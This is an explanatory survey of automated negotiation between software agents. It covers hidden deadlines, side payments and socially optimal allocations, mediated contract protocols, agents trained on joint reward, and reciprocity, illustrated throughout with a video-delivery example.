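The lie works because one agent's actions can fulfil another's goal by accident. Hiding a goal is less useful where this can't happen. For example, a courier that conceals a letter has to deliver it itself. Zlotkin and Rosenschein had found earlier that hiding tasks does not benefit an agent in such settings if doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately. A consumer agent could try the lie if it learned that the video firm had to run all its jobs tonight for another customer.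 It could say it was happy to wait a day, pay the lower price, and still receive the video within six hours.

Agents that declare how much a goal is worth have the same reason to understate it as agents that bargain over a price, and they run the same risk of ending without a deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compared a "strict" mechanism, which ends talks if both agents claim that their goals are not worth the cost of acting alone, with a "tolerant" one, which lets them continue.

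Suppose subtitling a film costs $80 and the subtitles are worth $50 to each of two companies. Neither would buy them alone, so the strict rule, though stable, leaves them without subtitles even if both are honest. The tolerant rule allows the deal, and honest companies pay $40 each. But one company could claim that the subtitles are worth only $30 to it, pay $30 and leave the other to pay $50. To do this safely, it needs to know that the subtitles are worth $50 to the other company, because if it claims too little, there is no deal.

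### Hidden deadlines

Deadlines matter even when both agents know the surplus. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, analysed agents that keep their deadlines private and can make offers at any time. In the only equilibrium, both wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent that faces it concedes everything. If the provider agent must settle within 40 minutes and the consumer agent has an hour, both wait 40 minutes, and then the provider agent accepts $80.

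An agent that offered to share the surplus earlier would reveal that its deadline was close, and the other side would do better to refuse and wait. In most cases, patience and attitude to risk do not affect the result.

Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*, give each agent more realistic knowledge, in the form of a private estimate of the other's deadline and reservation price with two possible values for each. Each agent uses a time-dependent tactic, and the one with the longer deadline again gets the whole price surplus. Patience now determines when they settle. They agree at the start if delay hurts both, and at the earlier deadline if either benefits from delay.

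An agent that misjudges when the other will leave can lose the deal. In one simulation, a consumer agent that benefits from delay knows that the provider agent will leave at one of two times. If the probability of the earlier time is at most about 0.3, the consumer agent does best to wait for the later one, but both agents lose if the provider agent leaves early.

Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2004), in *An agenda-based framework for multi-issue negotiation*, proved that strategies of this kind form an equilibrium even though neither agent knows the other's beliefs. They assumed that the seller's highest possible reservation price is below the buyer's lowest, so a deal is always possible and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2005), in *Bargaining with incomplete information*, varied what the agents know. In some cases the agents split the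 surplus equally, in others one agent takes all of it, and the outcome is not always Pareto-optimal.

If the agents' values are hidden, waiting can convey information. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1992) describes sellers that reveal their costs by how long they hold out, since a seller with a low cost loses more from delay. The delay makes the signal believable but uses up part of the gain from trade. *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information* predicts that some pairs settle gradually and others all at once at the deadline. It also predicts that worse consequences for missing the deadline lead to more deals, with a larger share of them made at the last moment.

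These predictions don't fit well with the tournaments, where agents concede gradually and often share the surplus. This is partly because a tournament agent cannot assume that its opponent has worked out the equilibrium. If the opponent might give up early or break off the negotiation, waiting for an all-or-nothing outcome is a poor strategy.

### Which assumptions can software agents meet?

Kraus lists rational behaviour, large computing capacity and strict protocols as the main requirements of formal bargaining theory. Software agents easily meet the protocol requirement, because a program can reject any message that breaks the rules. They also follow a strategy fixed in advance, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider this a better match for game theory than human behaviour.

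Remembering how many rounds have passed is another advantage. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) analyses bargainers who lose track of this. In one equilibrium, the proposer makes greedy offers until the last round and the other side rejects some of them, so forgetfulness alone can delay a deal. An agent can avoid this cause of delay by keeping a log of the rounds.

Working backwards from a deadline is quick for one price with known figures, but it takes much more computation when there are several issues and each agent has many possible types. Larson (2002) studied agents that must spend time computing the value of a joint plan while they bargain over it. In equilibrium they compute and make no offers until the first deadline, as in Sandholm and Vulkan's result.

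More computing can't give an agent the other side's figures, though. Most of the theory also requires both sides to agree on how likely each figure is. A consumer agent may know from past jobs that video firms' costs usually fall between $70 and $95, but the provider agent may have different information about its customers. The consumer agent may not even know its own owner's figure. If the company has never worked out what faster delivery is worth, the $130 is only a guess.

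An agent also can't be sure that its opponent reasons as the theory requires, because a stranger built the opponent. Equilibrium is still a useful benchmark, including for agents built on language models, but it may predict their behavior poorly. Crawford's *Efficient mechanisms for level-k bilateral trading* replaces equilibrium with traders who think only a limited number of steps ahead. The revelation principle then fails, so theorists can't simply study traders who report truthfully to a referee in place of real protocols. A designer has to test the actual rules with the agents likely to use them.

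## Do self-interested deals add up to the best result for the group?

Bargaining theory mostly studies one deal at a time, but agents in a market make many, and an early deal can affect which later ones are possible. In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006) asked where a long series of deals ends if every agent accepts only deals that benefit it.

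In this model, a fixed group of agents holds a fixed set of items that nobody can split or share, such as servers or tasks. Each agent puts a value on every bundle it might hold, and a bundle of tasks has a negative value because the work costs money. A deal is any change in who holds what, involving any number of agents and items. It may include side payments among the agents, which must sum to zero. An agent agrees to a deal if it gains more than it pays, compared with what it holds now, and it does not think ahead. This rule is stricter than individual rationality because every participant must gain something.

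### Why payments lead to the best total

The main lemma is that side payments can make a deal benefit everyone involved exactly when the deal raises the sum of the agents' utilities.

To prove this, suppose first that a deal benefits everyone involved. Each of them gains more utility than it pays, and the payments sum to zero, so the group's total utility rises. Conversely, suppose a deal raises total utility by S in a group of n agents. Let each agent pay its own gain minus S/n, so that an agent with a loss receives money. The payments then sum to zero, and every agent ends up better off by S/n.

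Suppose the companies in the video job have provisionally agreed on 24-hour delivery at $82, which gives the consumer $18 and the provider $22. Switching to 6-hour delivery raises their total by $10. Under the formula in the proof, the consumer pays $25 more and each side gains $5. Any price between $102 and $112 would also leave both better off. At $105, for example, each would have $25.

A cooperative agent would approve the same switch. So when agents can pay each other, cooperative and self-interested agents can agree to the same changes, and self-interest affects only the price.

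Any sequence of such deals therefore ends at the highest possible sum. Tuomas Sandholm first proved this for agents trading tasks. There are only finitely many ways to share out the items, and every deal raises the sum, so the group never returns to an earlier allocation and must eventually stop. If it stopped short of the highest sum, moving directly to the best allocation would raise the sum, so some set of payments would make that move benefit everyone, and the agents would still have a deal to make.

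The order of the deals doesn't matter. No early deal can prevent the group from reaching the best result, and if the agents run out of time, they keep what they have gained so far.

The proof also requires that agents can find and agree on a deal of any size. Endriss and colleagues acknowledge that hidden values can prevent this. In a 2005 version of the paper, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues list further simplifications. Trading costs nothing in the model, but if discussing the faster delivery cost each company $6 of staff time, the $10 gain would not be worth pursuing. Deals in the model also have no effect on outsiders. If the rush job delayed another customer's work and cost that customer $15, the two companies would still go ahead, and the three together would be $5 worse off.

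The theorem also requires agents to accept small gains. The 2005 list includes a "demanding" agent that wants at least 10 units from every deal. If either side of the video job had such an agent, the switch would fail because the other side would get nothing.

### What happens without money

Agents may need a lot of money to reach the best allocation, because an agent may have to pay out almost as much as it gains in utility along the way. Endriss and colleagues think it is questionable to assume that agents have enough money when the negotiation is meant to share out scarce resources, since money is also scarce.

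If the companies in the video job could not change the $82 price, the provider agent would refuse 6-hour delivery, and the sum would stay at 40.

For groups without money, Endriss and colleagues use a slightly looser rule, under which agents accept a deal if nobody loses and at least one gains. Every sequence of such deals ends at a Pareto-optimal allocation. As before, each deal raises the sum, so the process stops, and it can't stop while some change would help one agent without harming any other. The rule has to be looser because an agent without money may have nothing to offer for an item its holder doesn't need. With money, even a tiny payment would persuade the holder to give it up.

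Pareto-optimality is a weak guarantee, since both delivery times meet it at a fixed price of $82.

Agents can reach the highest total value without money when each item is either useful to an agent or not, and a bundle is worth the number of useful items in it. They only need to give items they can't use to agents who can, as two departments with spare meeting rooms could do. The method fails once one department needs a room slightly and the other needs it badly.

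### A swap that single moves cannot reach

With money, the agents may still have to make complicated deals. Suppose provider 1 has agreed to do task A and provider 2 has agreed to do task B, at these costs:

| | Provider 1 | Provider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task A alone | $10 | $6 |
| Task B alone | $6 | $10 |
| Both tasks | $30 | $30 |

The total cost is $20, and it falls to $12 if the providers swap tasks. But if only one task moves, one provider does both and the total rises to $30. Provider 1 would save $10 by handing over task A, but provider 2's costs would rise by $20, so no payment could make this move benefit both. Agents that can trade only one task at a time therefore stay at a total of $20.

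The two providers could get through the bad step if provider 2 trusted provider 1 to complete the swap. Suppose provider 1 pays provider 2 $10 to take task A. Provider 2's cost is now $30, and it would pay up to $24 to get rid of task B, so provider 1 can charge $23 for taking it. Provider 2 would then have spent a net $19 instead of its original $10, even though the total cost had fallen to $12.

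Dunne (2005), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, gives this kind of risk as one reason agents refuse short-term losses. He compares it to a chain letter, where people sensibly decline to send money now for a larger sum that may never arrive. Agents may also refuse because computational limits prevent them from searching far enough ahead to see that an item that is useless now will become useful later.

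Sandholm classified the deals that agents might need:

| Contract type | What changes hands |
|---|---|
| Original | One task passes from one agent to another |
| Cluster | Several tasks pass from one agent to another |
| Swap | Two agents exchange one task each |
| Multiagent | Any number of agents take part, each passing at most one task to each of the others |
| Combined | Any number of tasks move between any number of agents |

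*On Optimal Outcomes of Negotiations over Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2003) gives an example that needs a cluster deal, in which several items are sold together. One agent holds two items that are together worth 7 to it and 8 to another agent. If it sells either item alone, it loses 4 or 5 in value and the buyer gains only 3. If it sells both for 7.5, each agent gains 0.5.

A multiagent deal can be necessary to lower the total cost when three providers each want a different provider's task. Suppose each can do its own task for $10, the next provider's for $6 and the remaining one for $20, and that taking on more than one task costs at least $60. If any two swap, their combined cost rises from $20 to $26. If all three exchange tasks in a circle, so that each does the next provider's task, the total falls from $30 to $18.

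Sandholm found that agents could fail to reach the best total welfare even when they used all four simpler types of contract, and that only the combined type guaranteed it. In his experiments, original contracts led to the highest welfare when there were many agents for each task, and cluster contracts when there were few.

Endriss and colleagues proved a stronger result. For any deal, however large, that cannot be split into separate deals between separate groups of agents, there are some preferences and a starting allocation for which the group can reach the best total only through that deal. The proof gives the target allocation the highest total and the starting allocation the second highest, so every other deal lowers the total. The two providers are in this position because the starting allocation costs $20, the swap brings the cost to $12, and both alternatives cost $30. The result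 holds even if each agent only distinguishes good bundles from bad ones.

A protocol that limits the size of deals, such as a Contract Net in which agents pass on one task at a time, therefore can't guarantee the best total for every group. Larger exchanges can be worth the extra computation, though. *K-Swaps* describes an algorithm that lets several cooperative agents exchange several tasks at once. The algorithm significantly reduced the team costs of solutions produced by several existing methods.

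### When one task at a time is enough

Single moves are enough if values are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its items. The group's total is then also a sum over items. If that total is not the highest possible, some agent must hold an item that another agent values more, and selling the item to that other agent raises the total.

If costs in the example were additive, either provider could do both tasks for $16. Provider 1 could pay provider 2 $8 to take task A, lowering the total cost from $20 to $16. Provider 2 could then pay provider 1 $8 to take task B, lowering it to $12.

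Endriss and colleagues report two extensions. First, if the items fall into groups of at most k, and the value of an item depends only on others in its group, deals of up to k items are enough to reach the best result for the group of agents. For example, if editing and subtitling the same film form such a group, and no group is larger, agents would need to trade at most two tasks at once. Second, one-item deals are still enough if an agent also puts some value on holding nothing, but any wider class of preferences includes cases in which they fail.

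Many providers will not have additive costs. A video firm with spare servers may handle one rush job cheaply but have to rent machines for a second. Two jobs can also cost less together than apart, for instance if they use the same footage. In either case, the firm's agent may need to negotiate several jobs at once.

### How long the path can be

Even when one-item deals can reach the best allocation, it may take a very long sequence of them to get there. In an example from Dunne, two agents share four items. The first agent starts with none and should end up with items 1, 2 and 4, which would normally take three transfers. But Dunne chose the utilities so that total utility rises along only one path, which takes seven deals. The first agent receives item 1, then item 3, then item 2, gives back item 1, receives item 4, gives back item 3 and receives item 1 again.

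For m items, with m at least 7, Dunne showed that the shortest path can require at least this many deals:

(77/256) × 2ᵐ − 2

With 20 items, self-interested agents can need more than 315,000 deals, although agents willing to accept temporary losses would need at most 20. Limiting how many agents can take part in each deal can also greatly increase the number of deals needed. Dunne constructed cases in which k agents could finish in a single deal, but would need exponentially many if at most k − 1 could take part in each, and could not finish at all if at most k − 2 could.

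Dunne concedes that the utilities in his basic construction are highly artificial and unlikely to occur in practice. He also got a slightly weaker but still exponential bound for utilities where an extra item never makes an agent worse off.

It can also be hard to tell whether a path of deals exists. For one-item deals that each raise the total, the problem is NP-hard even with two agents, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Dunne and Chevaleyre proved the stronger result that it is PSPACE-complete in *Negotiation Can be as Hard as Planning*. Such problems need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time. They include classical AI planning, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Deciding whether every sequence of such deals reaches the best total, from every starting point, is coNP-complete, and researchers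 generally believe coNP-complete problems are easier than PSPACE-complete ones.

Dunne and Chevaleyre contrast this with auctions for bundles of items, where choosing the winning bids is NP-hard. Letting agents negotiate among themselves therefore doesn't avoid the computation an auctioneer would face. But these results are about predicting where the deals could lead. Two agents can check whether a trade benefits them without solving that problem, and each trade they make still raises the group's total.

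### Simulations of self-interest and joint gain

Simulations can help estimate how much value agents usually lose, rather than how much they lose in the worst case. *Reallocation Problems in Agent Societies* (Nongaillard and Mathieu, 2011) reports simulations of 50 agents trading 250 items without money. Each agent's values were random and additive. Because agents in practice can't always deal with everyone, the simulations covered several networks of contacts, with 100 runs from different starting allocations for each combination of network and preferences.

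They compared two rules for accepting a deal. Under the "rational" rule, an agent accepts only if its own utility rises. Under the "social" rule, the two agents accept if their joint utility rises, even if one of them loses. The table gives the final total as a percentage of the highest possible:

| Who can deal with whom | Rational: one-for-one swaps | Rational: up to two items each | Social: one-item gifts | Social: up to two items each |
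|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with everyone | 96.6 | 97.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Random half of all pairs | 94.8 | 95.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Small world, where many agents have one contact | 80.8 | 84.8 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Grid of neighbours | 79.0 | 81.3 | 86.2 | 86.1 |

Self-interested agents lost only about 3% of the possible total when they could deal with anyone. The network had a larger effect, since even agents that accepted every deal with a joint gain lost about 14% on a grid.

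Nongaillard and Mathieu conclude that generosity is essential for reaching the best total. This holds in their model only because the agents have no money. By the lemma, two self-interested agents that could pay each other could agree on exactly the deals that the social pairs accepted. With everyone in contact, known values and enough cash, they would also reach 100%. The gap between the two rules therefore measures how much of the total is lost without side payments.

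Payments would not remove the losses caused by the network. In one of the researchers' examples, agent 1 and agent 3 each hold an item that the other wants much more, but both can deal only with agent 2, which has little use for either item. Agent 2 could profit by buying one item for more than it is worth to agent 2 and reselling it, but agents that judge each deal separately never do this.

Earlier simulations suggest that the losses from self-interest shrink in larger groups. In *A Multi-Agent Resource Negotiation for the Utilitarian Social Welfare*, Nongaillard, Mathieu and Jaumard found that when every agent could deal with every other, self-interested swaps fell 2.15% short of the best total with 50 agents and 500 items, and 1.15% short with 200 agents and 2,000 items. The gaps grew to 6.7% and 2.5% when agents could exchange bundles of any size as well as make single swaps, probably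 because the wider choice led some agents into early trades that left them with no way to improve later.

Simple deals look good in these figures because the values were additive. In the two-provider example, agents restricted to single moves would still pay $20 instead of $12, whichever rule they followed.

Self-interested deals did far worse on the utility of the worst-off agent. Even when any two agents could deal, the rational rule reached only about 20% of the best possible level. An agent that started with few items had little to trade, and richer agents had no reason to help it. The social rule for this measure allowed a deal only if the poorer of the two agents after it was better off than the poorer one before it. With gifts and swaps, agents following this rule reached 99.9% of the best possible level.

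Endriss and colleagues proved that deals of this kind always reach the highest level if any number of agents can take part in a deal. Side payments don't guarantee this, because they lead self-interested agents towards the highest total, which may require one agent to hold almost everything.

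## What happens when agents aim for the best joint result?

Two agents can follow the social rule from those simulations, accepting every trade that raises their joint utility, only if they can compare their utilities. Cooperative agents have no reason to hide these values, but there may be too many to compute or send. A contract with 50 yes-or-no clauses has about 10¹⁵ possible versions, and the value of one clause may depend on several others. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to approach the best joint result using only a little of this information.

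### Asking for a few figures

Boutilier, Das and colleagues (2003), in *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation*, consider a data centre where a resource manager divides computing capacity among several workload managers. Each workload manager serves its own group of customers, whose contracts pay more for faster responses. To find out what a given amount of capacity would earn, a workload manager has to work out the best way to use it, often with a simulation. It can do this for only a few amounts, and the answers change with demand.

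The resource manager therefore asks for a few values and assumes that extra capacity never makes a workload manager worse off. Suppose the video firm has 10 servers to share between its video division and a web-hosting division, which give these answers:

| Servers | 0 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the video division | $0 | $50 | $60 |
| Value to the web division | $0 | $20 | $70 |

Giving each division five servers would certainly earn the firm $70. But the video division might earn $50 with one server and the web division might earn $70 with nine, for a total of $120, so the firm could miss out on up to $50 by splitting the servers evenly. This worst-case loss is the maximum regret, and the resource manager looks for the allocation that minimizes it.

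If $50 is too much to risk, the resource manager asks for more values in the ranges that are still uncertain. Suppose the video division answers that two servers are worth $15, and the web division answers that eight are worth $30. Then no allocation can earn more than $85, so giving each division five servers earns at most $15 less than the best allocation. Each division has worked out four values instead of eleven.

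In simulations with three and four workload managers, targeted questions like this cut the maximum regret roughly exponentially, much faster than random questions or questions that halved every range. The method works less well when values jump, for example because a customer pays only for responses within one second. In the worst case, no finite number of questions can guarantee a regret below half of the largest amount at stake. The calculations also became too slow with more than four workload managers and more than 15 questions each.

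The method depends on honest answers. Boutilier and colleagues can assume honesty because all the workload managers belong to one organisation, and each value measures a contribution to the organisation's income. A workload manager whose own budget depended on its capacity would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Improving a single draft

When people negotiate a complicated contract, a mediator sometimes writes a single draft and keeps revising it in response to both sides' criticisms. *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) turns this practice into a protocol for software agents. Its contracts have 100 possible clauses. Each agent has a random value for every pair of clauses, and that value counts only if the contract contains both. In the video job, for instance, subtitles might be worth more to the consumer if the contract also included a translation.

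The mediator starts with a random draft and adds or removes one clause at random. Both agents vote on the change. If both accept, the mediator continues from the new draft. Otherwise, it returns to the last draft both accepted. It never sees either agent's utilities.

Klein and colleagues tested two ways of voting. A firm agent accepts a draft only if it is better for that agent than the last accepted one. A yielding agent may also accept a worse draft, with this probability:

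chance of accepting = e^(−loss ÷ temperature)

The "temperature" starts high and falls during the negotiation. A yielding agent has a 61% chance of accepting a loss of 5 when the temperature is 10, but less than a 1% chance when it is 1. By the end, the yielding agent behaves like a firm one. Programmers use the same technique, simulated annealing, to find the best solution when a simpler search could get stuck on one of many merely good solutions.

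Two yielding agents reached 98% of the highest possible joint utility, while two firm agents reached 86%. Firm agents get stuck because each change has to benefit both. A companion paper, *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003), describes a typical run in which the mediator found only two such changes. If the clauses did not affect each other's value, firm agents would do nearly as well as yielding ones, reaching 98% on average.

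A yielding agent still judges drafts by its own utility, so it isn't cooperative in the sense of aiming for the joint total. But Klein and colleagues had two firm agents vote on their joint utility, and each got more utility for itself than when both voted on their own.

Yielding agents settled after about 800 proposals, compared with about 100 for firm agents, and every vote reveals a little about an agent's preferences. *Nonlinear Negotiation Approaches for Complex-Network Optimization* (2019) uses a similar mediator on a problem inspired by how Wi-Fi networks choose their channels.

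### Agents trained on joint reward

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, pairs of small neural networks learned to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had a hidden value from 0 to 10 for each kind of item. The agents took turns until one accepted the other's latest proposal, and both got nothing if they ran out of turns. The number of turns varied at random, so neither agent could count on making the last offer.

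Some pairs trained on the sum of both rewards, while in others each agent trained on its own reward. In some versions, the agents could see each other's binding proposals or send non-binding messages. Unlike today's language models, these agents began without any language, so their messages were strings of symbols with no meaning until the agents gave them one. The table shows how much of the highest possible joint reward the pairs obtained.

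| What the agents could exchange | Trained on joint reward | Trained on own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Free messages only | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Visible proposals and free messages | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.77 |

Most of the gap between agents trained on joint reward and self-interested agents comes from the training objective. When the agents exchanged nothing and had to accept proposals without seeing them, those trained on joint reward were 0.18 ahead. Free messages added another 0.04 for them but did not help the self-interested agents, which mostly repeated a single symbol and randomly took turns claiming everything. Self-interested agents did much better when they could see binding proposals. Each then got more than half of what it could have earned from the whole pool, and the two shares were about equal.

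The jointly trained agents also disclosed less, because only the agent that moved second revealed its values in its messages. From the messages, a separate program predicted that agent's values correctly 81% of the time, compared with 26% for the agent that moved first and 20% by chance. The first agent compared the second agent's values with its own and proposed a division. Similarly, in the video job, the consumer agent could state its values of $100 and $130, and the provider agent could choose 6-hour delivery without revealing its costs.

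The scores measure only the agents' combined result, so a high score doesn't mean that both agents did well. The study included the version without communication partly because one agent could take every item it valued at all, which might produce a surprisingly high total.

### Mixing own and joint gain

The jointly trained agents learned with partners that shared their objective. HerbT+, designed by Stern and colleagues, has to look for joint gains with strangers that may be selfish and that reveal only their offers and answers. Its adjustable weight β runs from 0 (own gain only) to 1 (joint gain only).

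HerbT+ estimates how likely each opponent is to accept a contract and uses that probability as a rough measure of the contract's value to the opponent. If the provider agent rejects $90 for 6-hour delivery and asks for $110, HerbT+ learns from one rejected offer and one that the provider would accept. It then gives every possible contract two scores. The joint score averages HerbT+'s own utility with the squares of the estimated probabilities, which reduces the effect of bad estimates. The individual score counts only contracts above a minimum utility that falls over time, and it favours those that the opponents are likely to accept. HerbT+ combines the two scores using a weight β and proposes the contract with the highest result.

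HerbT+ can settle early if a good joint deal is available, because it makes its final decision without an acceptance threshold. Most rival agents refuse any contract below a threshold that they lower slowly, as Boulware agents do.

Stern and colleagues compared it with 15 top agents from the yearly competition, in three-party negotiations against a pool of 63 agents. The table gives the average joint result with β = 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second column shows how much of a deal's value remained if the parties agreed only in the last round.

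| Scenario | Value left at the end | HerbT+ | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.354 | 0.271 |
| B | 50% | 0.277 | 0.251 |
| C | 80% | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| D | 100% | 0.744 | 0.763 |
| E | 50% | 0.655 | 0.640 |
| F | 50% | 0.595 | 0.538 |
| G | 80% | 0.596 | 0.592 |

HerbT+ came first in six of the seven scenarios and fifth in scenario D, where delay carried no penalty. Its advantage came mainly from speed. In scenario A, its negotiations lasted an average of 85 of the 180 rounds, compared with 108 for its closest rival, Atlas3. Without the penalty for delay, Atlas3 would have scored slightly higher there, at 0.589 against 0.586. A consumer agent that needs the video tonight would therefore benefit more from this strategy than one that can negotiate all week.

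With β = 0, when only its own gain counted, HerbT+ still beat most of the other agents in most scenarios but came first only in scenario B. Atlas3, which won both the individual and social-welfare categories in 2015, usually did better than HerbT+ at this setting.

### Households that lend each other electricity

*Automated Peer-to-peer Negotiation for Energy Contract Settlements in Residential Cooperatives* (Chakraborty, Baarslag and Kaisers, 2019) simulates neighbours with solar panels and batteries whose agents negotiate loans of electricity. A loan has two terms, the amount and the time of repayment. In a small example, one household needs 1 kilowatt-hour now. It asks for half of that, to be returned in two hours. The other household refuses and offers the full amount, repayable in four hours, and the first accepts.

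Each agent rates a loan by its own household's preferences. One household may care more about energy lost in charging its battery, and another about relying less on the outside grid. Each agent also sets a minimum utility for any loan it offers or accepts, and more cooperative agents set a lower minimum. Agents pursue the joint objective through their choice of partner. An agent usually returns to the neighbour with which its past deals came closest to the highest Nash product, and occasionally tries another at random.

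The simulation covered nine households over one week, using real data on household electricity use and solar output. When agents learned whom to approach, 85% of negotiations succeeded, compared with 80% when they chose partners at random. All nine households did better than when each managed its battery alone. The Nash product of their gains, measured against not using the batteries at all, also rose. Chakraborty and colleagues give two inconsistent pairs of figures for the Nash product, which correspond to a typical gain about 50% or 70% larger than with separate batteries.

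However, the largest flow between the group and the outside grid rose from 2.40 to 6.34 kilowatts, which was still within the connection's limit. The average of the peak flows fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.36. The agents had no reason to keep the peak down, because it did not affect their utilities. A larger cooperative might have to include the peak in its agents' preferences, or the network operator would bear the cost of their deals.

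All households gained again when the group grew to 100. The researchers made the extra 91 by copying the original load and generation profiles with small changes. The test therefore shows that the method can handle a larger group, but not how much a more varied neighbourhood would gain.

### When only one side cooperates

Suppose the consumer agent truthfully states that 6-hour delivery is worth $130 and offers to split the surplus evenly. The provider agent claims a cost of $125 instead of its real $80. It also claims a cost of $100 for 24-hour delivery, so that 6-hour delivery still looks better. The declared surplus is $5, so an even split sets the price at $127.50. The consumer gets $2.50 of the real $50 surplus, and the provider gets $47.50.

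The experiments with 100-clause contracts show the same weakness even though neither agent lies. The next table gives each agent's result as a share of that agent's best contract, and the joint result as a share of the best joint total.

| Agents | First agent | Second agent | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firm | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| First firm, second yielding | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Both yielding | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

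A yielding agent accepts almost anything early on, so a firm opponent can pull the draft towards the contract that suits it best. Against a yielding opponent, an agent gets 0.99 by being firm and 0.84 by yielding. Against a firm one, it gets about 0.73 by being firm and 0.51 by yielding. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent does better by being firm whatever the other does, but two firm agents both do worse than two yielding ones.

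Yielding agents can protect themselves by yielding less. When Klein and colleagues started these agents at a low enough temperature, firm opponents could no longer exploit them, but the joint result was only slightly better than that of two firm agents.

### Recognising the other agent

An agent could also begin by yielding and become firm if the other side turns out to be firm. Since yielding agents accept many more drafts, an agent can tell the two types apart by their votes. Unfortunately, the difference becomes clear only after several hundred proposals, and the agents had already settled 40% to 60% of the final joint utility in the first 100. The table shows what an agent earns with each strategy, in raw utility:

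| Own strategy | Against firm | Against yielding | Against recognising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 400 | 700 | 500 |
| Yielding | 180 | 550 | 550 |
| Recognising | 340 | 550 | 550 |

Klein and colleagues call the result inconclusive because yielding is still not the best choice against every opponent. But the table does improve on the original dilemma. If both agents use the recognising strategy, neither gains by becoming firm, since it would get 500 instead of 550. Two firm agents also have no reason to change, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. Agents might also drift from recognising to simple yielding, since the two strategies earn the same against each other, and a firm newcomer could then earn 700.

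Being able to identify opponents can also help a self-interested agent exploit cooperative ones. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* also describes an experiment in which one agent trained against a group of ten, some self-interested and some trained on joint reward, and was then tested only against the jointly trained members. With visible proposals and one such member in the group, a self-interested agent that moved first obtained 0.81 of its maximum when it could not identify its opponents and 0.96 when it could. With five such members, the figure rose from 0.82 to 1.00. A jointly trained agent in the same position improved its joint result only from 0.91 to 0.95 with one such member and from 0.90 to 0.94 with five. These tests do not show whether identification would have protected the jointly trained agent from selfish opponents.

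### Letting the mediator yield

Klein and colleagues found a better remedy, in which the agents can stay firm but the mediator sometimes continues from a draft that one or both have rejected. It does so less often as time passes. Simple yes-or-no votes gave poor results, so each agent also marks its vote as strong or weak. The mediator scores a strong accept as 1, a weak accept as 0, a weak reject as −1 and a strong reject as −2, then adds the two scores. It adopts any draft with a total of at least 0.

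For example, if the consumer agent strongly wants subtitles and the provider agent weakly objects, the total is 0 and subtitles go into the draft. So a change can go through when it helps one side a lot and hurts the other a little. Honest agents reached 99% of the best joint total this way, although each vote gave the mediator only two bits of information.

The agents now have a reason to exaggerate. An agent that marks every vote as strong can override weak objections and block the other side from doing the same. The simple mediator therefore brings back the prisoner's dilemma:

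| Mediator | Both honest | One exaggerates | Both exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.84 each | Exaggerator 0.93, honest agent 0.66 | 0.81 each |
| With a running limit | 0.84 each | Exaggerator 0.78, honest agent 0.81 | 0.79 each |

Limiting the number of strong votes did not solve this. A low limit removed useful information, and a high limit let an exaggerator save its strong votes for the end. The solution was to count how often each agent won over the other's objection and never let either get more than three wins ahead. In the second row, an agent does better by being honest whatever the other does. An exaggerator uses up its wins on changes that barely help it, while an honest agent spends them on changes that matter. Two honest agents reach a joint result of 98%, almost as good as with the simple mediator.

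The agents must trust the mediator, which can ignore their votes and might favour one side, so Klein and colleagues also tested a version without one. The agents take turns proposing changes to the draft. If the votes reject a change, a fair dice roll that both agents can see determines whether to keep it anyway. Each agent starts with two tokens and must hand one over whenever it overrides the other. This version reached 99% of the best total in about 200 exchanges, compared with 2,500 proposals in the version with a mediator.

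These results don't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because the theorem covers parties that take part only if they expect not to lose, and the simulated agents could not walk away from a bad contract. The researchers tested several ways of exaggerating but did not prove that honesty is always best. They also acknowledge that their contracts were fairly easy to optimise, because the clauses interacted only in pairs.

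### Returning favours

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can reward cooperation without a mediator. The best-known method is tit-for-tat, in which an agent copies the other's last move. Sen (1996), in *Reciprocity*, argues that this is too crude when favours differ in size. If A spends five minutes collecting B's photographs and then asks for a two-hour round trip to the airport, tit-for-tat requires B to agree. Tit-for-tat also gives no guidance on the first move, and two agents that start by refusing will refuse forever.

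Sen's agents keep a balance with each partner, equal to the help received minus the cost of the help given. They decide on a request by chance:

chance of helping = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((extra cost − f × average cost − balance) ÷ s))

Here f sets how generous the agent is towards strangers, and s sets how sharply its answer changes with the cost. Suppose two video firms sometimes take over each other's work, an average job costs $80, f is 0.5 and s is $10. If the firms have no history with each other, the chance that one grants a favour that would cost it $40 is 50%. If the other firm has given $20 more help than it received, the chance rises to 88%. If the other firm owes $20, the chance falls to 12%. Because some first requests succeed, cooperation can begin without any agent fully trusting a stranger.

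Sen tested the rule on simulated couriers that could carry each other's parcels. A courier could ask for help only if this added less work for the helper than it saved the courier, so every favour improved their joint result. The balance therefore served as a side payment, made in later favours instead of money. Groups of self-interested couriers that followed the rule came close to the best possible throughput and shared the work fairly.

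The protection takes time to develop. In a later paper, *Believing others*, Sen acknowledges that selfish agents can exploit reciprocating ones in the short run, and the approach assumes that agents stay for a long time or that the group changes slowly. Each balance covers only one pair, so a selfish newcomer could collect a few favours from every courier before they all stopped helping. In *Reciprocating with learned models*, Biswas and Sen (1998) had agents learn how each partner decides whether to help and also take this into account when the partner asks for something. Both methods give little protection to a company that buys a single video.

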